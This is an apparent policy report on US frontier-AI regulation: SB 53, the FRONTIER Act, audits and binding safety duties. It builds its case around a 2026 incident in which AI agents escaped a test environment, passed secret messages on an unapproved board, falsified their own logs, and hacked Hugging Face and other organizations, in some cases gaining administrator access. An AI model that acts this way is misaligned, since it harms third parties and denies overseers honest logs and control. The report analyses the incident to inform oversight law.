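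Those cases concern harm to individual users, but California has now applied the same kind of law to the testing of dangerous models. In its November lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and failed to follow its own internal policies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation, along with any profits the company made through the alleged misconduct. A court could also order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas the only sanction SB 53 specifies for a developer that breaks its framework is a fine. Consumer-protection law may therefore be a stronger way to enforce a published promise than SB 53, which California wrote for that purpose.

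A plaintiff can sue a developer for negligence even if it made no promise, but must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. If the developer skipped a precaution listed in its own framework, a jury could take that as evidence of carelessness. Following the framework would not be a complete defense, because courts can find that a whole industry's normal practice is too lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them at the time.

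People normally can't sue for negligence until they have suffered harm, which is too late to prevent it. The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits are trying to act sooner. In November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them suspend further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The nonprofits may struggle to show that they have been injured themselves.

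Investors could sue under securities law over a false safety claim before anyone is hurt, if the truth comes out and the share price falls. The law also covers private share sales, but a company listed on a stock market has many more investors who can sue together, and their losses could far exceed SB 53's penalties. But investors have a harder case to prove than California would. They must usually show that the company knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the falsehood cost them money. They may be unable to show a loss, because a developer could endanger millions of people without lowering its share price. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vaguely optimistic statements, such as a company saying it takes safety seriously.

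Whistleblower claims protect the people who might supply evidence for other claims against the developer. SB 53's burden of proof favors employees, who have to show only that reporting a danger was more likely than not a contributing factor in their punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. But employees can win only court orders and legal fees under the new provisions, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), and would have to seek compensation under other laws. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed.

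### Do lawsuits lead developers to promise less?

A developer can lower its legal risk under most of these laws by making vaguer promises. Suppose one developer promises three weeks of outside testing for every new model, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both test for two weeks, the attorney general could fine only the first, because only the first has broken its promise.

There is little evidence so far on how strongly developers respond to this incentive. Zhu's study of framework revisions found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, but some of those revisions came before SB 53 took effect. By contrast, OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with regulators in mind and still included loss of control, a category that the Midas Project says is missing from the company's voluntary framework. The Governance Framework's four categories match those in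 the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so OpenAI may have promised more because an outside standard specified which dangers to cover.

SB 53's penalties are probably too small to have much effect on what developers promise or whether they keep those promises. A developer that would save far more than $1 million by skipping a test has little financial reason to keep a promise to run it, or to have its lawyers weaken that promise. Larger claims by investors or attorneys general would give developers a stronger reason both to keep their promises and to weaken them.

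Negligence law avoids much of this problem because courts judge a developer by what a reasonable developer would have done, whatever the company promised. The same would be true of a binding safety duty, such as the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk that New York's legislature originally passed. Lawmakers who want to require only disclosure could instead specify what a framework must promise, in enough detail that a vague one would not comply. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from adding disclosure duties, California could no longer make its own requirements more specific.

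## What did California's disclosure law do when AI agents broke into other companies in 2026?

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By November the public knew that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. These break-ins were the first serious test of an American disclosure law for frontier AI. As far as the public record shows, none of them became public because of SB 53.

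### How the break-ins became public

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. OpenAI had reduced or switched off the models' usual safeguards because the test environment was supposed to have no internet connection.

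Agents running on the models got out anyway. They left each other secret messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and they falsified parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local, drawing on METR's investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing paper for state legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

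Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, eight days after the last of those actions. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, but it has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. It searched about 141,000 old test logs and found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Anthropic's models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described the search to legislators in August, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time, and AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI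 wegen Hacking-Attacken* also names Google.

The public waited longer to hear about some of OpenAI's other incidents. In May its agents hijacked a German website, but OpenAI's role wasn't known outside the company until Reuters revealed it in early September. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, IBTimes UK reports. The lawsuit also describes an attack on OpenAI itself, in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems.

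None of these accounts began with an incident notice to the state. A confidential notice could exist, but Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one in Germany.

### What SB 53 counts as an incident

A developer has to notify California's Office of Emergency Services only of a "critical safety incident", a term the Legislature narrowed while the bill was in the Assembly. The table compares the definition in the July 2025 draft, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, with the one that passed two months later. The last column gives the definition in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*.

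| Event | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as passed | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them | Reportable | Only if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behavior | Reportable | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
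| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |

Legislators made the cuts to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized them as limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". Under SB 53, therefore, if a thief copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to notify the state under the first category until someone got hurt. This is odd for a law about catastrophes, because a warning would be most useful when the theft happens.

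The attack on Hugging Face was clearly a loss of control, but nobody died or was injured. The July draft would probably have covered it, because investigating and repairing a break-in costs money. That draft would also have required the notice to go to the attorney general, who can sue, instead of to the state's disaster agency.

It is harder to say whether the attack met SB 53's test for deception. Agents that falsify their logs deceive their developer about what they are doing. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to produce it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking ability. The dispute would therefore be about whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could say that a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state could answer that the law requires increased risk, not actual damage, and that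 hundreds of agents working together without their developer's knowledge make a much worse loss of control more likely. The state's argument seems at least as strong, but no court has considered the question.

In a briefing paper, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that SB 53 required reports of incidents causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but it left out the category covering deception.

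### The hearing of 10 August

Two Assembly committees had already scheduled a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the attack became public. At the hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, did not publish their findings until late August, so Snow may not have known about the falsified logs. In September the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable.

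Seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her committee had examined the bill in detail before it passed. She did not accuse any company of a violation.

Much of what she would need to know is confidential, including whether OpenAI sends the Office its summaries of internal-use risk. If the three-month periods run from 1 January, the second summary would have been due around 1 July, after the irregular activity in May and about a week before the attack, though OpenAI may have set a different schedule. If it did send a summary then, the public cannot know whether it mentioned that activity or whether anyone at the Office asked about it.

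### What the investigators agreed not to examine

The fullest account of the attack came from METR and Redwood Research, which could investigate because OpenAI let them in. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out May. The investigators also agreed not to examine several questions, according to Mission Local:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far its security failures extended;
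- how well it investigated the incident and fixed the problems;
- whether it acted appropriately on what it knew, and when.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the researchers had done a good job but had not discussed OpenAI's failures as an organization. He said it was still an open question what the company knew and when. A regulator would probably start with those questions, and the answers would also help show whether OpenAI had followed its published framework, as SB 53 requires.

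METR and Redwood were probably right to accept the terms. If they had refused, the public might never have heard about the message board or the falsified logs. But OpenAI could set those terms because SB 53 gives outside investigators no right of access.

### The attorney general's investigation

State attorneys general acted without waiting for a notice under SB 53. In early August, a group of 15 led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the company at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents.

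The lawsuit that followed on 16 November gives a possible answer to Calvin's question. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. A duty to report those signs might have made OpenAI act if it had ignored them, but not if it had missed them, because it would have had nothing to report.

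OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Still, an official with a subpoena obtained a total that had apparently not been disclosed in ten months under SB 53, and the more serious incidents are the kind a disclosure law is meant to reveal.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

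On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). News reports called this a reversal because OpenAI had earlier resisted the bill. Diario TI is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not mention SB 53 by name.

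OpenAI proposed two changes to California's law, which Engadget quotes in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around the company's internal controls.

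The first proposal closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, and it would cover near misses because it applies to conduct that "could" do harm. But it applies only when both of its conditions are met, so it might not cover agents that hijacked a website without reaching any confidential information, and it would not cover agents that attacked only OpenAI's own systems. The second proposal would cover some of those cases.

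More importantly, both proposals go beyond disclosure. A duty to monitor models requires a developer to act on safety, regardless of what it publishes. After its own agents escaped, OpenAI did not suggest that longer model reports would have prevented it. The company has an interest in rules that bind its rivals to precautions it is already adopting, but that doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

OpenAI made its request ten days before the deadline for California's Legislature to pass most bills that year. In the autumn, Newsom signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order that called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, CBS News reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed a hearing for 27 October to review the law's results, under the title *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

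The law's definition of an incident seems not to have changed. In November, the governor's expert panel was still recommending that developers report more kinds of incidents. That month, Ziosi and colleagues, who defend SB 53 as a critical first step, wrote that California still had to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

### Would a better definition have been enough?

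Newsom's office defends SB 53 by saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On this view, the law failed in 2026 because of a drafting choice that legislators can reverse. Critics reply that a disclosure law could not have prevented the attack, however well legislators drafted it.

The definition explains why the state received no notice. SB 53 covers loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and without those five words, the attack on Hugging Face would have been reportable. The FRONTIER Act's reporting clause omits them, so it would have covered the attack, and a disclosure-only federal law could use the same clause. The fix is easy, but a federal ceiling on incident reporting would take away California's power to make it.

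A notice of the July attack would have done little good, though. Even if OpenAI had discovered the attack on 13 July, the day it ended, SB 53 would have given the company 15 days to file the notice. That deadline, 28 July, was a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly.

A broader definition would have helped most with the earlier incidents. If OpenAI had recognized the irregular activity in May as a loss of control, even as late as 31 May, a notice would have been due by 15 June, more than three weeks before the attacks of 9 to 13 July. A competent official could then have called the company and asked how the agents had got out and what was stopping them from doing it again.

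That only works if OpenAI recognizes the loss of control, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI learned of the July attack from its victim, and Anthropic found its break-ins only when it went back through its logs. A company that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report, so a reporting duty without a monitoring duty gives companies a slight incentive not to look. Even if a notice had arrived in June, the Office of Emergency Services could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

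A broad definition can also produce too many reports. If every loss of control counted, OpenAI alone might have sent more than 80 notices, to an office with two proposed positions for the work. Rep. Trahan's office does not say in its summary how serious a loss of control must be to require a report, so federal officials might have to set that threshold by rule. Eighty short notices would still be more useful than none, because a series of small escapes at one company is a warning even if none of them did damage.

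Both explanations are partly right. The narrow definition kept the state from receiving a notice, and legislators can broaden that definition. But even the best definition would not have helped OpenAI detect its agents' escape or given any official the power to halt the tests. Those two problems matter more to the risk of catastrophe than the definition does.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in defending the bill, so its text is better evidence than his opinion. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required reasonable safeguards before a developer released a model, but the agents escaped during internal tests. It would also have banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. That ban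 might have applied to the tests, but the state would have had to show that they risked far worse harm than they caused.

SB 1047 would also have required a way to shut models down, but a developer has no reason to use one while it thinks its agents are contained. The bill's annual outside audits would probably have been more useful. An auditor might not have found the software flaw that let the agents out, since nobody knew about it, but could have checked whether OpenAI had a reliable way to detect an escape.

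## How much would audits and binding safety duties add?

Even if an auditor had found that OpenAI could not reliably detect an escape, someone would still have needed the power to make the company fix the problem or stop its tests. Binding safety duties could provide that power.

### What an auditor can see

Auditors examine private material and question staff, while readers of disclosures see only what the developer decides to publish. How much auditors learn depends on the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and give cost estimates that they call highly uncertain.

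| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor examines | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of one model, a few private documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Models without safeguards, sample logs, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
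| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The best outside testing of AI models in January 2026 was at level 1, where the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to check that the company ran them as described. For GPT-6 Astra, a level 2 auditor could have rerun the biology tests that use unpublished data and asked why OpenAI set one threshold at 0.6. The auditor could also have read the incident records that California's attorney general later had to subpoena.

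Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, though they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. Some of them work for organizations that test AI models and could gain from an audit requirement. The price is not much of an obstacle, since a $1 million audit would cost a company with $1.5 billion in yearly revenue less than 0.1% of that revenue.

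They also warn that an accurate audit of one model can give a misleading picture of the whole company. An auditor might find that a developer's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier research model. For example, an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

### Who pays the auditor?

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain high-polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

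About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, the audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers' checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

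The changes made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The pollution levels they reported rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that actual pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58 percent of plants. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

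Duflo and colleagues made all four changes at once, so they can't say how much each one mattered. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat had clear pollution limits and a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. Honest audits gave that regulator better information, but they might have less effect on an AI developer if no official could act on them.

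Similar problems have appeared in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

CSIS notes that New York and California dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before enacting them, while Illinois kept it. The FRONTIER Act would require two forms of outside evaluation nationwide.

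Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House, the simpler audit would apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. A developer whose framework commits it to little could pass easily, unless the Commerce Department set demanding minimum requirements.

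Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers after approving their methods and confirming their independence from the AI industry. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, both for models it releases and for those it uses internally.

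The bill considers safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could allow a great deal of danger. For example, a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $10 billion, so its safeguards would pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion. The result would depend heavily on who estimated the benefits.

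Verifiers would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If a verifier reported a serious weakness, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or intended to do about it. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day if the developer withheld information, failed to respond or misrepresented the findings.

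The bill does not clearly require the developer to fix the weakness. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that instruction appears in a passage about licensing verifiers, so the rules might not bind developers. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this verification model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

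The bill also leaves out most of what Duflo and colleagues changed in Gujarat. Developers would choose their own verifiers and presumably pay them. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the engineers checked the auditors in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require random checks.

Its main safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fall below the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer ignored it. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors likewise needed certification and could lose it for false reports, and they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, but these rules did not keep them honest. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Immunity might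 attract firms to a risky new business, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

### Three kinds of binding duty

Even an excellent audit only produces a report. To require safety itself, legislators could impose a duty of reasonable care, ban the release of models above a certain level of risk, or give an official the power to halt a model.

A duty of reasonable care would write the standard from negligence law into a statute. Courts can expect more as better precautions become available, so the standard adapts to new technology, but a developer may not know in advance what a court will expect. Unlike ordinary negligence law, the statute could let the attorney general sue before anyone is harmed.

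A ban on releasing models above a risk threshold applies before the public can use them. New York's legislature originally passed such a ban. The main difficulty is deciding whether a model exceeds the threshold. A release ban also does nothing about the dangers a model poses while it is still inside the company. The FRONTIER Act has a risk standard but does not ban the release of models that fail it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this leaves the release decision to developers, who have a strong incentive to release.

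The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger was too urgent.

To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. A developer could request a hearing on the provisional order within 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, though the bill doesn't define that phrase. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

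The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, so a company that defied a 90-day order throughout could owe $900 million for a single violation. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. A developer would take these penalties far more seriously than SB 53's $1 million maximum.

The Secretary might still be unable to use this power in time. Had the FRONTIER Act been in force in May 2026, when OpenAI detected irregular activity, the Secretary could have stopped its tests only by finding that a catastrophe was a present or impending risk. That would have been hard to show from a few odd logs. Section 8, which creates the power, would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used an export-control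 directive to block non-U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models. If the Act passed, officials could not use such a directive to address an imminent catastrophic risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the government should have the power to block a model's release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares the proposals they published in June. OpenAI's proposal would require the federal testing center, CAISI, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like aviation safety regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

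### Why audits and duties work better together

Extending the earlier example gives a rough idea of how much these measures might add. Suppose audits raise visibility from 0.5 to 0.7 and the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.9, because finding problems is an auditor's job. Suppose also a power to halt raises the chance of timely action from 0.3 to 0.6. As before, the figures are illustrative, and acting on a danger halves the risk from it.

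| Law | Visible | Noticed | Acted on in time | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.75% |
| With audits | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 9.45% |
| With a power to halt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 7.5% |
| With both | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 18.9% |

Audits alone add 5.7 percentage points and the power to halt alone adds 3.75, but together they add about 15. Audits give officials better information and so more reason to use the power, which in turn lets them act on an auditor's warning. With both, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would still fall only to about 8.1 percent. With auditors like those under Gujarat's old system, the gain would be much smaller.

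### The case for holding off

Many people who take catastrophic risk seriously doubt that the law should go this far yet. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. If nobody can measure a danger, an auditor can't certify that a model is free of it, and a ban based on it would be either ineffective or arbitrary. Definitions also take time to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report.

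The immaturity of AI testing as a science is a strong objection to a numerical limit on risk, but a weaker one to audits. Many of the questions that mattered in 2026 were factual, such as whether a test environment had an internet connection or whether anyone was reading the logs. Auditors could answer those without waiting for the science to mature.

Fixed standards may also become outdated quickly. A law that required a particular test in 2026 might force companies to keep running it after every model had memorized the answers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could change their methods as the science improved. But the bill's computing threshold for coverage is less flexible, because the Under Secretary could raise it but could not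 lower it as training became more efficient.

Competent auditors are also scarce. Khan warns that building a group of qualified assessors will take years, and that if Congress displaces state laws before then, neither level of government will have a working system. She was writing about OpenAI's proposal, but the same could happen under the FRONTIER Act. Its rules for licensing verifiers would be due 180 days after enactment, and the largest developers would have a year from the licensing of the first suitable verifier to hire one, but the preemption clause has no such delay. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers to cover, government inspectors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

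The biggest worry is that a bad audit could do more harm than no audit. People who distrust a company's safety claims might believe them if an outside firm endorsed them, and officials might turn their attention elsewhere. Even an accurate certificate can be out of date within a week if the developer changes the model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

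However, a certificate can only falsely reassure people who believe it. Gujarat's regulator thought the old audits were useless and barely reviewed them, so the audits probably wasted money more than they misled anyone. The public might trust a federally licensed AI auditor much more, so a bad audit could mislead more people. That risk is a good reason for Congress to require random checks and have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor, but a less convincing reason to leave developers' claims unchecked.

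### The White House Accord

Voluntary audits are one possible compromise while the science develops. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

The accord could give auditors practice and help them develop better methods, which would answer some objections to requiring audits. But it is not legally enforceable, so a company could choose a lenient auditor, restrict what the auditor saw or drop the arrangement when it became inconvenient, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

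A company could make its promise more credible by writing the audit into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. If the company then skipped the audit without first changing the framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty.

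## Would states pass binding safety duties if Congress left them free?

If no state would ever have required more than disclosure and audits, Congress would give up little safety by preempting stricter state laws. As of early December 2026, no state has a binding safety duty for frontier models, either in force or due to take effect. But the California and New York legislatures have each passed one, and in both cases the governor got rid of it.

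### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener's first bill included binding duties from the start. The April 2024 version required safeguards against "critical harms" and a new state body to oversee developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Both requirements remained in some form when the bill passed that August.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) combined disclosure, yearly outside audits and binding duties. It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure.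 If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for most purposes.

The ban exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so the state would have had to show that the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 were unreasonable before it could apply the ban to them.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the penalty for a first violation could reach $100 million, which is 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

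Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that legislators had weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

### New York's release ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. According to the National Law Review, it prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

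Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with the ban still in it. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called obligations like this ban "fundamentally different" from transparency requirements in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. But Hochul signed only after legislators agreed to amend the act, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new text removed the release ban and copied most of its framework and reporting duties from SB 53. The new text also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

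New York law contained a binding safety duty for about three months, though the governor and legislators had already agreed to rewrite the law. No other state has come as close to imposing such a duty.

Sources disagree about when New York dropped its audit requirement. Cooley lists the removal among the changes made in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the requirement was in the bill as introduced but not in the final version. CSIS's comparison of AI laws also says legislators dropped it before enactment.

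The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience regulating banks' cybersecurity, can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers must also pay a fee and file a statement of their ownership and contact details before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a licence, but the statement doesn't cover the safety of the company's models.

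### Utah and Illinois in 2026

In Utah, Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It also would have required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. The bill required no audits and no particular level of safety, yet the White House told the state's Senate majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable". No one on a House committee voted against the bill, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

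The administration also opposed Illinois's SB 315, without success. The Illinois House passed it unanimously in May (Varona 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Since the act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the auditor should discover when they don't. But like SB 53, the act sets no minimum for what developers must commit to in those frameworks.

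The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also bars the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The text repeats SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

Illinois legislators anticipated a weak federal law. The engrossed text of their bill would let developers comply with federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules also required independent audits. A disclosure-only federal law would therefore leave Illinois's audit requirement in place unless it preempted state law.

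### California's market for auditors

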